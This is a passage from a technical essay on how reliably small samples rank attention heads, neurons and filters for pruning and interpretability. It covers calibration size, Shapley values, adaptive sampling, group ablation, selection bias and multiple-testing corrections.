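Choi and colleagues also repeated the pruning with five random seeds, apparently with 32 items each time. With half the heads removed, the standard deviation was 3.5 points on QNLI and 1.4 on SST-2. If the seed determines which items are drawn, drawing different items at one sample size can change the results about as much as varying the sample size across the whole range tested.

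To judge what steady accuracy says about the ranking, we need to know how much accuracy a useless ranking would lose. Choi and colleagues removed random heads as a comparison. These are average results over the eight tasks, which scored 86.80 before pruning:

| Heads removed | Random heads | Lowest gradient scores | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.67 | 86.42 | 0.75 |
| 30% | 79.59 | 84.47 | 4.88 |
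| 50% | 69.82 | 79.50 | 9.68 |

Removing 10% of heads at random lowers accuracy by only about a point, so almost any calibration set would look adequate at that level. When 50% are removed, accuracy is nearly 10 points higher with the gradient ranking than with a random one, which shows that 32 items provide useful information about which heads matter. Accuracy also varies most between calibration sets at this level.

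The comparison fits an older finding by Budhraja, Pande and colleagues (2020). In *On the weak link between importance and prunability of attention heads*, they removed a large fraction of heads at random from BERT and other transformers with limited effect on accuracy. They concluded that researchers' beliefs about the roles of heads are a weak guide to which ones to prune.

Steady accuracy is even weaker evidence of a reliable ranking when pruning has reduced the model to guessing, because it will then score about the same whichever heads are missing. On three benchmarks with LLaMA-2-7B, accuracy after pruning by the gradient score had standard deviations of 0.2 to 2.4 points across calibration sizes. But with 60% of heads removed, the model scored 28% on HellaSwag, 22% on ARC-Challenge and 51% on Winogrande, where guessing would give about 25%, 25% and 50%.

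### How different heads can give the same accuracy

In this invented example, a researcher wants to remove two of a model's six heads. Heads C and D carry the same information, so the model needs only one of them. The same is true of E and F. The numbers are the percentage points of accuracy lost when each head is ablated on its own.

| Head | Full test set | Sample 1 | Sample 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
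| A | 20.0 | 22.0 | 19.0 |
| B | 8.0 | 7.0 | 9.0 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| E | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| F | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The researcher removes heads C and E based on Sample 1, and D and F based on Sample 2. Suppose removing either pair lowers accuracy on the full test set by 1 point. The resulting accuracy is identical, although the pairs share no heads and the rankings correlate at only 0.43. Anyone who read the results as a description of the model would conclude from Sample 1 that it uses D and ignores C, and from Sample 2 the reverse.

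A third sample might rank C and D lowest. Removing both could lower accuracy by 12 points, and researchers could not predict that drop from the single-head scores. If any two of the four weak heads are equally likely to rank lowest, a third of samples will put a head and its substitute in the bottom two. As researchers remove more heads, they are more likely to remove both a head and its substitute, which may partly explain why accuracy varies more at 50% than at 10%.

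Something similar happens in real models when researchers change the score. On MNLI with 10% of heads removed, BERT's accuracy was 84.04% whether the heads were chosen by the gradient score or by HIES. The two pruned models matched the original to slightly different degrees, so they can't have lost exactly the same heads. With 30% removed, accuracy was 82.25% with the gradient score and 82.50% with HIES, even though the gradient score tends to remove heads from the lower layers and HIES removes them from throughout the model. Budhraja and colleagues found that when they trained pruned models further, the remaining heads compensated roughly equally.

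Pruning also depends only on which heads fall below the cutoff, not on the order of the heads on either side of it. In Choi and colleagues' scores for BERT on MRPC, a paraphrase task, all 12 heads in the first layer scored below 0.10, on a scale where the top head scores 1.00. Removing 10% of the heads means removing 14, and a small sample could reliably identify those 12. Several other heads scored 0.10 or 0.11, so the choice of the last two probably depends on the sample, but a wrong choice there should do little harm.

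### Long texts, neurons and individual weights

Researchers who prune large language models usually calibrate on long passages of ordinary text, so 128 calibration items can contain far more data than 128 questions. *Two for the Price of One* (Makni, Ponomareva and Mazumder, 2026) uses 128 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 262,144 tokens, from C4, a collection of web pages, and describes this as the standard set. By comparison, the Spearman-Brown formula estimated that ranking Pythia-160M's heads with a reliability of 0.9 would take 800 short documents, or about 102,000 tokens.

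However, tokens from the same passage aren't independent. If the measurements at any two tokens in a sequence correlate at 0.1, the formula for effective sample size gives the 262,144 tokens the same precision as about 1,270 independent tokens, or about 12,200 if the correlation is 0.01. A researcher with a fixed number of tokens would therefore get a more precise ranking from many short passages than from a few long ones, if the components behave similarly in both.

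Makni and colleagues prune individual weights rather than whole heads or neurons. Their method also adjusts the remaining weights to compensate, so good performance after pruning depends partly on that adjustment.

Their results show that pruning can change a lot inside a model that still performs well. Removing half the weights of Qwen3-4B raised its perplexity on C4, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 19.85 to 21.85. Makni and colleagues then used the model's gradients to rank 1,000 training texts by their estimated influence on its predictions. The rankings before and after pruning correlated at 0.93 by one estimate, but at only 0.21 by another that adjusts for how sharply the loss curves in different directions. These are rankings of texts, but head scores also come from gradients, so they may also change even when perplexity changes little.

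Liu, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *GPrune-LLM*, directly compared rankings of neurons, which they scored by activity on the calibration text rather than by ablation. The median rank correlation was 0.98 between samples from the same source, but only 0.62 between Wikipedia articles (WikiText2) and Wall Street Journal news (the Penn Treebank, or PTB). Correcting for sampling noise by dividing 0.62 by 0.98 gives 0.63, so even unlimited text from both sources would hardly bring the rankings closer. The 0.98 applies only to activity. Neurons' effects on performance may be much noisier, as the effects of heads were in the Pythia models.

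Liu and colleagues also pruned LLaMA-2-7B to half its size after calibrating on each source:

| Model | Perplexity on WikiText2 | Perplexity on PTB | Average accuracy on seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 12.2 | 48.4 | 62.9% |
| Calibrated on WikiText2 | 42.8 | 152.5 | 41.5% |
| Calibrated on PTB | 63.9 | 119.6 | 40.6% |

The choice of calibration text changed average accuracy by only one point. Guessing would give an average accuracy of about 36%, so the two pruned models have similar accuracy partly because both have lost most of their ability. The choice of text had a large effect on perplexity, and each model was better at predicting text from its own calibration source.

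Adding a second kind of calibration text can make a pruned model less accurate. Using a different activity score, Liu and colleagues pooled WikiText2 and PTB into one calibration set. Perplexity on PTB improved from 154 to 114, but average accuracy fell from 45.7% to 42.0%. Averaging the two sets of scores or ranks lowered accuracy by about as much. Their own method, which compares neurons within groups that react similarly to a change of text, raised accuracy to 47.2% with the same two sources.

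Ai, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *NIRVANA*, rank neurons and heads together by a gradient estimate of how much removing each one would change the model's output. They select calibration texts for which the pruned model's output stays closest to the original's, and claim that this effectively makes the quality of pruning independent of the size of the calibration set. Even if it does, the ranking may still vary with size. Because the selected texts are not a random sample, the usual standard errors don't describe how far scores on them are from scores on the full test set.

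### Which uses of a ranking a small set can support

A few dozen items can be enough to choose a small share of a model's heads to remove. The ranking doesn't have to be stable for this, because the researcher can test the pruned model on separate items and measure how much performance dropped. With BERT, 32 items were enough to remove 30% of the heads for an average loss of about 2 points. Removing half is riskier, because another set of the same size could produce a model that scores several points higher or lower on some tasks. Researchers who prune that heavily should try several calibration sets and test the resulting models on the kind of text they will have to handle.

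When neurons are scored by their activity, one calibration set of standard size may well be enough to settle most of their ranking for text from the same source, but no increase in its size will settle their ranking for text from another source.

A successful pruning run is not enough to show that particular heads do or don't matter. Researchers also have to rank the heads again on other items, as in the resampling experiments, and jointly ablate heads they suspect can substitute for each other. Pruning provides almost no evidence about the order of the most important heads, because it doesn't remove them.

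Michel and colleagues did run one test that depends on which head ranks first. For each of BERT's 12 layers, they looked for the single head that best preserved accuracy when they removed the layer's other heads. They chose it once using the evaluation items and once using 5,000 training examples. The two choices gave identical accuracy in nine layers, probably because they were the same head, and differed by at most 0.12 points in the other three. This suggests that 5,000 examples were enough to find a good head in each layer, but the test doesn't show whether 32 would have been enough.

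## Ranking neurons and spending items adaptively

Scoring the 36,864 neurons of GPT-2 small exactly on 1,000 items takes almost 37 million runs, and most of those runs probably go to neurons with effects close to zero. Researchers can save runs by dropping the clear cases early, screening neurons with gradients, or disabling many components at once. These methods reduce the number of runs much more than the number of items, because components near the cutoff are still hard to separate.

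### The Shapley value of a neuron

If two neurons can substitute for each other, ablating them one at a time gives both a score of zero. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) avoids this with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's result among its members. It studies image classifiers, where a "neuron" is a filter that detects one pattern across the whole image.

Imagine adding the neurons to a network one at a time in a random order. A neuron's contribution is the change in performance when it joins the neurons that came before it. Its Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders:

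φ(i) = average over orders of [V(S with i) − V(S)]

Here S is the set of neurons that come before i, and V is the network's performance when the output of every neuron outside S is fixed at its average.

Suppose a network succeeds if either of two neurons works. When neurons are added in random order, whichever of the two comes first gets all the credit, so each has a Shapley value of one half. Ablating either one alone changes nothing, so each has an ablation score of zero. Shapley values and ablation scores can therefore rank neurons differently even with unlimited items.

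Nobody can try every order, so Ghorbani and Zou estimate the average in three steps:

1. **Sampling.** They draw a random order, disable the neurons in that order starting from the intact network, and record each change in performance. This gives every neuron one sample. For Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 filters, a full order requires about 17,216 tests of the network.
2. **Truncation.** Once performance falls below a threshold, they count the contributions of all the remaining neurons as zero. This saves close to a factor of ten.
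3. **Adaptive sampling.** They keep a confidence interval for each neuron's value and continue sampling only the neurons whose interval contains the current k-th largest value. They stop when no such neurons remain, apart from those within a small tolerance of the cutoff.

Truncation makes individual samples noisy. If it reduces computation by a factor of ten, a typical neuron contributes in about one order in ten. Even if its contribution were the same in each of those orders, the standard deviation across all orders would be three times the mean, so reducing the standard error to 10% of the mean would take 900 orders.

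On SqueezeNet, a smaller classifier with 2,976 filters, ordinary sampling needed about 100,000 samples per filter. With k set to 100, adaptive sampling needed fewer than 10,000 for most filters. The two sets of values had a rank correlation of 0.988, so adaptive sampling lost little accuracy.

These samples are orders, not test images. Ghorbani and Zou measured performance on a random batch of images. Sampling more orders also reduces the noise from images if each order uses a new batch, but if all orders share one batch, it only makes the ranking for that batch more precise.

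### How few filters mattered

Disabling the 10 filters with the highest values in Inception-v3 lowered its accuracy from 74% to 38%, and disabling the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Disabling 20 random filters made no difference. Ghorbani and Zou set aside 25,000 images for testing, so the drop in accuracy also occurred on images that were not used for ranking.

With 25 images, Ghorbani and Zou found 10 filters whose removal reduced accuracy on carousels to 20%. Removing the top 10 from a gradient method, which also used 25 images, reduced it only to 64%. This shows that 25 images can be enough to find filters that matter for one kind of object, but not that another 25 would pick the same ones.

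The ranking also depended on the task. Ghorbani and Zou scored the filters again by how much each one helped an attacker who altered images to cause a chosen wrong answer. These scores had a rank correlation of only 0.3 with the scores for ordinary accuracy. Both the images and the metric had changed, so the low correlation doesn't measure sampling noise.

These results come from old image classifiers and may not carry over to language models. Training can also change how hard filters are to rank. When Ghorbani and Zou trained SqueezeNet with dropout, which switches off random filters during training, the Shapley values clustered closer to zero. Removing the top 30 filters still destroyed the network's performance.

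Vahedifar, Ray and Zhang (2026) use the same three steps in *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* to help a network learn tasks in sequence without forgetting earlier ones. After each task, they rank the filters on a tenth of that task's data, freeze the highest-ranked ones, and leave the rest trainable. With ImageNet divided into 10 tasks, their network reached 41.3% accuracy, higher than the other methods they tested that store no old images. As with pruning, freezing a different set of filters might have worked as well, so this accuracy is weak evidence that the ranking is stable.

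### What it costs to find the top k

The number of items a component needs depends on its distance from the cutoff. Let b be a value halfway between the true effects of the k-th and (k + 1)-th components. A component with true effect μ(i) and noise σ(i) per item needs roughly

n(i) = [z · σ(i) / (μ(i) − b)]²

items to fall on the correct side of b. With adaptive allocation, the total number of runs is the sum of n(i) over all components. With equal allocation, every component needs as many items as the hardest one.

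Suppose a researcher wants the top two of five components, each with a noise of 0.5 per item. The cutoff is 0.25. Allowing 1% for each component keeps the total chance of error below 5% and gives z = 2.326.

| Component | True effect | Distance from cutoff | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.25 | 22 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.05 | 541 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.05 | 541 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.20 | 34 |
| E | 0.00 | 0.25 | 22 |

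Adaptive allocation takes 1,160 runs, while equal allocation takes 2,705. But the researcher needs 541 different items either way, because B and C have to be tested on all of them.

The saving is much larger for neurons because far more of them are clear cases. Suppose 300 of GPT-2 small's neurons are close enough to the top-100 cutoff to need 4,000 items each, and the rest need 50. Adaptive allocation would take about 3 million runs, compared with 147 million if every neuron got 4,000 items.

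It helps to shuffle the items once and test every component in that order until its place in the ranking is clear, which keeps the advantage of comparing B and C on the same items.

In practice, the researcher doesn't know the true effects or the cutoff and has to estimate both during sampling. The formula also requires infinitely many items for a component exactly at the cutoff. Ghorbani and Zou's tolerance avoids this by stopping the procedure when the remaining uncertainty is too small to matter. Vahedifar and colleagues' published algorithm has no tolerance. The neuron currently in k-th place is at zero distance from the cutoff, so it remains undecided as long as its interval has any width, and some other limit would have to stop the sampling.

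### Why repeated checking needs wider bounds

A 95% confidence interval has a 5% chance of being wrong when the sample size is chosen in advance. An adaptive procedure checks many times and acts the first time a component seems clear of the cutoff, so it has more chances to be wrong. If two components have equal effects, testing at the 5% level has a 5% chance of finding a false difference with one test, 14% with five equally spaced tests, and 19% with ten. The chance approaches 100% as the number of tests grows.

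One solution is to divide the permitted error among the checks. In the five-component example, ten checks would reduce the permitted error per component from 1% to 0.1% at each check and raise z to 3.09. A and E would need 38 items each, D 60, and B and C 955 each. The total would rise to about 2,050 runs, which removes most of the saving.

A researcher who doubles the number of items between checks can go from 10 items to 5,120 in ten checks, but each component may use up to twice as many items as it needs. In the example, the total would be 2,720 runs, slightly more than with equal allocation. This comparison favors equal allocation unfairly, because the researcher would have to know beforehand that 541 items were enough. With tens of thousands of neurons, adaptive allocation would keep most of its saving even with wider bounds.

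A greater danger is that a small sample can miss rare effects. A neuron that matters on only 1% of items has an 80% chance of showing no effect on the first 22. The normal formula would then give a zero-width interval, and the procedure would drop the neuron.

Ghorbani and Zou use a bound that guards against this, the empirical Bernstein bound. In its usual form, the half-width after n samples is

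σ̂ · √[2 ln(3/δ) / n] + 3R · ln(3/δ) / n

where σ̂ is the measured standard deviation, R is the range of possible effects, and δ is the permitted error for that check. The second term stays large for small n even when every measured effect is zero. If effects can range from −1 to 1 and δ is 0.001, the half-width after 22 zeros is still about 2.2. It takes about 960 items to fall to 0.05. The protection is therefore expensive, and it requires a known range, which log-probability doesn't have unless the researcher caps it.

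Vahedifar and colleagues use the normal formula with the same critical value at every check. Their intervals are narrower but don't account for repeated checking, and their method can drop a neuron whose first few contributions are all zero.

### Screening by gradient

Screening neurons with attribution patching and then taking exact measurements of only those that pass avoids most of the runs. With 1,000 items and 500 neurons that pass the screen in GPT-2 small, the exact stage takes 500,000 runs, compared with 37 million for measuring every neuron.

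Kramár and colleagues point out that exact ablation in the final stage reveals any unimportant neuron that screening kept by mistake, but an important neuron that screening dropped is never measured again.

Attribution patching can miss an important neuron when the neuron's effects cancel. A neuron can affect the output both directly and through later layers. If these two effects are large and nearly opposite, a small error in the gradient estimate of one can make their sum look close to zero. Kramár and colleagues found important neurons in Pythia-12B that attribution patching had ranked far too low, apparently for this reason. They recovered these neurons by repeating the estimate with the gradient through one layer removed at a time, then averaging the absolute values of the results. This takes one extra backward pass per layer.

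More items can help with cancellation, because whether the two effects cancel tends to depend on the prompt. Kramár and colleagues found that the correction helped less across many prompts than on single prompts. More items would not fix the recurring errors that Zhang, Zheng and Wang found in GPT-2.

Kramár and colleagues also describe a check for components the screen missed. They replace the outputs of random subsets of the components that weren't finalists. For each component, they compare the average effect of the subsets that include it with that of the subsets that don't, and use the differences to calculate an upper limit on the largest effect still missing. When they spread the test over many prompts, it took much less computation than measuring 1,024 finalists exactly on every prompt. The limit assumes that effects roughly add up and that the measurements aren't heavily skewed,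 so the check could miss a neuron with a large effect on very few prompts.

They also tested an adaptive method that uses no gradients. In each round, they measure every remaining component on one new prompt pair, then test the components with the highest averages on all the pairs. With N components and D pairs, they fully test N/D components per round, which divides the runs about equally between searching and checking. For GPT-2 small's neurons and 120 pairs, that is about 307 neurons per round. This method finds important neurons early if they matter on many prompts.

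### Disabling random groups

Another way to save runs is to disable many components at once and work out their individual effects from the results. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, do this for attention heads. Each test uses a "mask", a random list of heads to disable, and records the model's accuracy on 100 items. They then model accuracy as a baseline plus the sum of the disabled heads' effects:

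accuracy(mask) ≈ baseline + Σ x(i) over the disabled heads

Because there are more heads than masks, many sets of effects x would fit the data. Bair and colleagues choose among them with Lasso, a form of regression that penalizes effects in proportion to their total size, which pushes most of them to zero. Lasso works best when only a few heads matter and their effects roughly add up.

They tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, using GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The table shows how much accuracy the model lost when they ablated the five highest-ranked heads, and what share of the top 2, 5 and 10 heads from one-by-one ablation the method also found.

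| Masks | Points of accuracy lost | Top 2 found | Top 5 found | Top 10 found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40.6 ± 6.8 | 50% | 33% | 20% |
| 200 | 44.1 ± 10.3 | 67% | 40% | 27% |
| 300 | 52.4 ± 3.9 | 67% | 53% | 27% |

Ablating five random heads lowered the score by about 6 points, and ablating the top five from one-by-one ablation lowered it by 47.9. With 300 masks, the method found a set that did at least as much damage as the one-by-one list, though it shared only about half its heads with that list. Bair and colleagues explain that two heads cause most of the loss, so the order of the others matters little.

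The one-by-one list is also uncertain if it used only 100 items. If ablating a head with no real effect changes 10% of answers at random, its measured effect has a standard error of about 3 points. Among 1,000 such heads, the largest apparent drop in score would be about 10 points by chance. Bair and colleagues say that 100 items kept head rankings stable, though they didn't tune the number extensively. This seems too optimistic for the whole ranking, but 100 items could easily identify a head like the top one on their list, which lowered the score by 28 points when ablated alone.

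Smaller samples gave more variable results. Bair and colleagues used only 6 prompts to find heads involved in swearing. Across the six models they tested, the damage from ablating the top five heads had standard deviations of 6 to 30 points, compared with 4 to 9 for the maths problems. The number of prompts may not explain the whole difference, because the swearing score counts words instead of correct answers.

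Adding masks can't compensate for having too few items. If every mask uses the same 100 items, extra masks only bring the estimates closer to the heads' scores on those 100. It is better to spread the runs over more items. Suppose a researcher has B runs, uses m items per mask, and estimates a head's effect by comparing masks with and without it. Let G be the variance between masks due to the other disabled heads, and σ² the variance between items. The variance of the estimate is then proportional to

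(G · m + σ²) / B

which is smallest when m is 1. The researcher should therefore pair each mask with a new item, as Kramár and colleagues do in their random-subset test, and subtract the intact model's result on that item.

Ablating heads in groups can also hide the effects of individual heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, Bair and colleagues found that ablating either of two heads alone lowered the maths score by about 81 points and damaged most other abilities. If masks disable 5% of heads, about one mask in ten includes at least one of these two. The model then has little accuracy left to lose, so that mask gives almost no information about the other heads. Heads that substitute for each other cause a different problem, because their effects aren't additive.

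*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) compared group results with direct ablation on 25 items per type of task. One test used 256 masks of 32 heads and another used 1,024 masks of 8. The method found the dominant head for arithmetic in a Qwen model and the top head for questions about digits in a Llama model, but it did not recover every top-five set. The Qwen head's effect was about five times that of any other head in the top five, which makes it easy to find. In the Llama model, the larger test required as many ablations as testing all 1,024 heads separately.

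In *See What I See, Know What I Think*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ranked the 1,152 heads of Qwen3-4B using 200 masks, with 100 items per mask. That takes 20,000 runs, compared with 115,200 for ablating each head separately. Each mask disabled about 5% of the heads, so each head was off in about ten masks. If accuracy varied between masks with a standard deviation of 5 points for reasons unrelated to a given head, a simple comparison of masks with and without that head would have a standard error of about 1.6 points. Even if none of the 1,152 heads mattered, disabling one of them would then appear to lower accuracy by about 5 points by chance. Regression can reduce this noise by accounting for the other disabled heads, but small effects would still be hard to detect.

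Chen and colleagues used the ranking to decide which stored keys and values one copy of the model should pass to another. They added up the scores of the four heads that share each set of keys and values, which gave 288 groups, and kept only the highest-ranked groups. The table shows the second copy's accuracy when it could also see the question.

| Task | 10 selected groups | 10 random groups | 50 selected groups | 50 random groups |
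|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88.3% | 88.4% | 87.6% | 60.5% |
| ARC-Challenge | 87.3% | 86.3% | 86.2% | 58.3% |
| MATH-algebra | 69.9% | 69.8% | 57.7% | 48.4% |

With 10 groups, the ranking did no better than chance on two tasks and only a point better on the third. The top 10 may still have been right, because the second copy could answer from the question itself. With 50 groups, the ranking was clearly better than chance. Chen and colleagues caution that many lower-ranked heads had estimated effects at or near zero, so how they broke ties could change which groups they kept. They don't treat the result as evidence of how many heads matter.

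Applying this method to neurons would be harder. According to the theory that Bair and colleagues cite, the number of masks needed grows roughly as k · log(N/k), where k is the number of components that matter and N is the total. Finding 100 important neurons among GPT-2 small's 36,864 would therefore take about 22 times as many masks as finding 5 heads among 1,024. A mask that disabled 2% of the neurons would switch off 737, and their small effects could add up to enough noise to hide the few neurons that matter.

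## Why selected components look better than they are

Components usually reach the top of a ranking through both importance and luck. The sampled items happened to make them look more important than they are. That luck doesn't carry over to new items, so their scores tend to fall when researchers measure them again. Statisticians call this selection bias, and it inflates the top scores even when the ranking has put the right components there.

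### The best of 144 heads that do nothing

Suppose a model has 144 heads, as GPT-2 small does, and ablating any one of them has no effect on accuracy on average. Each ablation changes correctness on 6% of items, half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right. The effect on a single item then has a standard deviation of √0.06, or 0.245, so a score based on 100 items has a standard error of 2.45 percentage points.

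If the noise is independent from head to head, the scores are like 144 draws from a normal distribution, and the largest of 144 draws lies on average about 2.64 standard deviations above the mean. The top head will therefore appear to lower accuracy by

2.64 × 2.45 ≈ 6.5 points

or typically 6 or 7 of the 100 items. On 100 new items, the expected drop for that head is zero.

For other cases, the calculation uses the expected maximum for that number of components instead of 2.64 and divides 0.245 by the square root of the number of items. The table gives the largest apparent drop in accuracy, in points, when no component matters.

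| Components | 100 items | 400 items | 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (one layer of GPT-2 small) | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 144 (its heads) | 6.5 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,600 (heads of Qwen3-14B) | 8.3 | 4.1 | 2.6 |
| 36,864 (neurons of GPT-2 small) | 10.2 | 5.1 | 3.2 |

Ranking 256 times as many components raises the largest effect due to chance by little more than half, while using four times as many items halves it. The figures in the last row are probably too high, because ablating a single neuron should change far fewer than 6% of answers.

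Heads measured on the same items usually share some of their noise, which lowers these figures. If the noise of any two heads had a correlation of 0.5, the largest apparent drop measured on 100 items would average 6.5 × √0.5, or about 4.6 points.

### Shrinking the scores

Now suppose that some heads do matter, and that true effects across heads follow a normal distribution with a mean of 1 point and a standard deviation of 2. With 100 items and the same noise as before, the scores have a standard deviation of √(2² + 2.45²), or 3.16 points, and the top score averages 1 + 2.64 × 3.16, or about 9.3 points.

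The reliability formula gives r = 4/(4 + 6) = 0.40, so on average 40% of a head's distance from the mean score reflects its true effect. The top head scored 8.3 points above the mean of 1, so its expected true effect is 1 + 0.40 × 8.3, or about 4.3 points, less than half of its score.

A shrinkage estimate applies this correction to every head:

estimated effect = mean score + r × (score − mean score)

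A researcher can estimate r from a split-half correlation, adjusted to the full number of items, or by subtracting the average squared standard error from the variance of the scores. With 400 items, r would rise to 0.73 and the scores would need much less correction. In the example where no head matters, r would be close to zero and the correction would remove nearly all the apparent differences.

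If every head has the same amount of noise, shrinkage changes the size of the estimates but not their order. If the noise varies, the noisier heads need more shrinkage, and some heads will change places in the ranking. With a mean of 1 point, a score of 7 with a reliability of 0.3 shrinks to 2.8, while a score of 6 with a reliability of 0.6 shrinks only to 4.0.

The formula works less well when a few heads have large effects and the rest have none. In the earlier example with four important heads out of 144, it would reduce a correct score of 1.00 to about 0.92. If new items are easy to get, measuring the selected heads again on those items is simpler.

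### A weaker effect in other training runs

A striking first result can weaken considerably when the test is repeated, as Bektursun (2026) found in *Borrowed Geometry* with an attention head in Google's Gemma 4 31B. Bektursun froze one layer of the model and trained a policy around it to move cubes with a simulated robot. One of the layer's 32 heads had already stood out in other tests because it attended strongly to matching words in English text and because ablating it damaged a version of the model that copied strings of bits.

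In one trained policy, zeroing this head reduced the success rate over 30 episodes from 63.3% to 10.0%. Zeroing a control head from the same layer reduced it only to 46.7%, so the drop from zeroing this head was 3.2 times as large.

Bektursun then repeated the comparison on policies trained from five random seeds. The ratio averaged 1.82 and ranged from 1.17 to 3.20. The five include the original policy, and without it the average is only about 1.5. The named head did more damage than the control in all five, so the direction of the effect was more consistent than its size.

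Bektursun chose the head for its results on other tasks, so this isn't a pure case of selection bias. Each seed also produced a different policy, so the lower ratio reflects differences in training as well as noise from the episodes. That noise was considerable. In the original policy, the two drops were 16 and 5 episodes out of 30, so one more failure with the control head ablated would have lowered the ratio to 2.7, and one fewer would have raised it to 4.0.

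The choice of control head also made the named head look unusual. When Bektursun ablated all 32 heads in the original policy, the named head ranked fourth and the control ranked 23rd. Ablating a head lowered success by 25.9 points on average, and ablating the named head lowered it by about twice as much. The three heads above it led by only one or two episodes, so its exact rank is uncertain.

### Measuring effects on the items used for selection

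The most direct way to introduce selection bias is to pick the top heads on a set of items and then report their effects on the same items. Neuroscientists call this circular analysis, or double dipping. They face the same problem when they pick the most responsive of some 100,000 voxels (small blocks of tissue) in a brain scan. Statisticians already understood the danger, but in 2009 *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, by Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, gave the first full account for neuroscience. The researchers examined 134 brain-imaging papers from five leading journals and found at least one circular analysis in 57 of them (42%). Another 20 gave too little information to tell. The distortions may often have been small, so the researchers didn't conclude that the papers' main claims were wrong.

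Kriegeskorte and colleagues also showed that splitting the data doesn't help if all of it has already been used for selection. They used the whole dataset to select voxels that responded differently to any two conditions, then trained a classifier on half the data and tested it on the other half. The classifier identified both the kind of picture a person was viewing and the task they were doing with more than 90% accuracy. It did equally well when the brain data were replaced with random numbers. When the voxels were selected without using the test half, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real data, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, while accuracy for the kind of picture fell to about 75%. A researcher who ranks heads on all the items and then sets some aside for testing makes the same mistake.

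Sorting heads into groups can also produce patterns from noise. Suppose a researcher measures the 144 useless heads on four tasks of 100 items each, and assigns every head to the task where ablating it lowers accuracy most. On average, ablating a head will appear to lower accuracy by 2.5 points on its assigned task and raise it by 0.8 points on the others, so the heads will seem to form four specialised groups.

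The remedy is to measure the selected heads on items that were not used to choose them. If items are scarce, cross-validation makes better use of them. The researcher divides the items into, say, five parts, ranks the heads on four, measures the top ones on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been used for testing. The researcher must redo the ranking from scratch each round, so the selected heads may differ between rounds.

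Michel recognised this problem in a blog post about the pruning experiments he ran with colleagues. He wrote that they had observed the effects of removing single heads "in hindsight on the test set", so they scored the heads on other data before pruning. They also found that the effects of removing each head correlated positively between two datasets for the same task, so the effects were not all noise.

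### Testing many heads without a correction

A researcher who tests each of the 144 useless heads for a drop in accuracy at the 5% level should expect about seven to pass. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, warns that uncorrected confidence intervals are too optimistic when someone picks the best of many components. The simplest remedy Asiaee lists is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error equally among the tests, as in the earlier calculation for separating a top ten from the rest. With 144 heads and 100 items, the correction raises the passing threshold from a drop of 4.0 points to a drop of 8.3.

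When many heads matter, that threshold will exclude a lot of them. Controlling the false discovery rate is less strict. It limits the expected share of useless heads among those that pass, usually to 5%. The standard procedure, by Benjamini and Hochberg, has three steps:

1. Calculate a p-value for each of the N heads and sort them from smallest to largest.
2. Find the last position i in this list where the p-value is no larger than i × 0.05/N.
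3. Select the heads in positions 1 to i.

If 20 heads pass, we can expect about one of them to be useless. The heads that only just passed are more likely to be useless than those at the top of the list.

Neither correction removes the inflation in the measured effects of heads that pass. With 100 items, a head with a true effect of 5 points clears the Bonferroni threshold of 8.3 points only about 9% of the time, when noise raises its measured effect. In those cases, the measured effect averages 9.4 points, nearly twice the true value. A stricter threshold increases this inflation, so the researcher still needs shrinkage or new items to estimate the effect.

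Selection can also bias comparisons between conditions. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to D. They selected voxels by comparing A with D, with a threshold corrected for multiple tests. The selected voxels appeared to respond significantly more to A than to B in 20 of 100 simulations, compared with about five expected from a valid test at the 5% level. Heads chosen for their effect on one task can seem specific to that task for the same reason.

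False discovery rate control also depends on testing against the right baseline, as the hundreds of significant heads at Saha Roy's NULL events showed.

Researchers who select whole circuits need a correction too. Asiaee tested five circuits on the names task and found that they restored between 0.959 and 0.972 of GPT-2 small's performance. With 2,000 samples, the narrower of two kinds of interval extended about 0.005 to each side, before any correction for choosing among the five. Those intervals are too wide to separate the best circuit from the next two, which scored 0.971 and 0.970.

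### Choosing k or the metric after seeing the results

A researcher might try the top 5, 10, 20 and 40 heads and report the number that gives the clearest result, or switch from accuracy to log-probability because the effect looks larger. Each extra option makes it more likely that something will look impressive by chance. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* describes how this happens gradually in neuroscience, where researchers alternate between preliminary plots and tests for months until they no longer know which came first.

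The cleanest remedy is to fix k and the metric before looking at the results. Researchers who would rather choose later can use the discovery items to choose and then test only that choice on held-out items, or they can report results for every k they tried.

A significance test can also account for the selection. Bektursun had named four heads that ranked in the top 38 of 192 on a measure of word matching and were also important in non-language tasks. If the two properties were unrelated, the probability that all four would rank in the top 38 would be only 0.0013. Bektursun then shuffled the word-matching scores 10,000 times and, for each shuffle, picked the best result from three measures of attention and three values of k, as a researcher searching for a pattern might. The probability rose to 0.013, ten times as high but still below 0.05.

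Five heads met the standard for importance in the non-language tasks, but Bektursun ran the shuffling test on only four of them, so the test does not account for the choice to leave out the fifth. That head ranked only 114th for word matching. Including it raises the original probability from 0.0013 to 0.006, which Bektursun reports, even before allowing for the other measures and values of k.

A metric can also select the wrong components for reasons unrelated to chance. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) ran automated circuit searches with 30 random seeds per task and 100 prompts per seed, then compared circuits of the same size from the same method. Researchers often choose between circuits by faithfulness, which measures how closely a circuit reproduces the full model's output. In some pairs, the more faithful circuit performed worse on held-out items. In one setting with zeros as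 the replacement output, it was worse by an average of 11.75 percentage points in these pairs. The average loss from relying on faithfulness would be smaller, because this figure leaves out the pairs that faithfulness ranked correctly.

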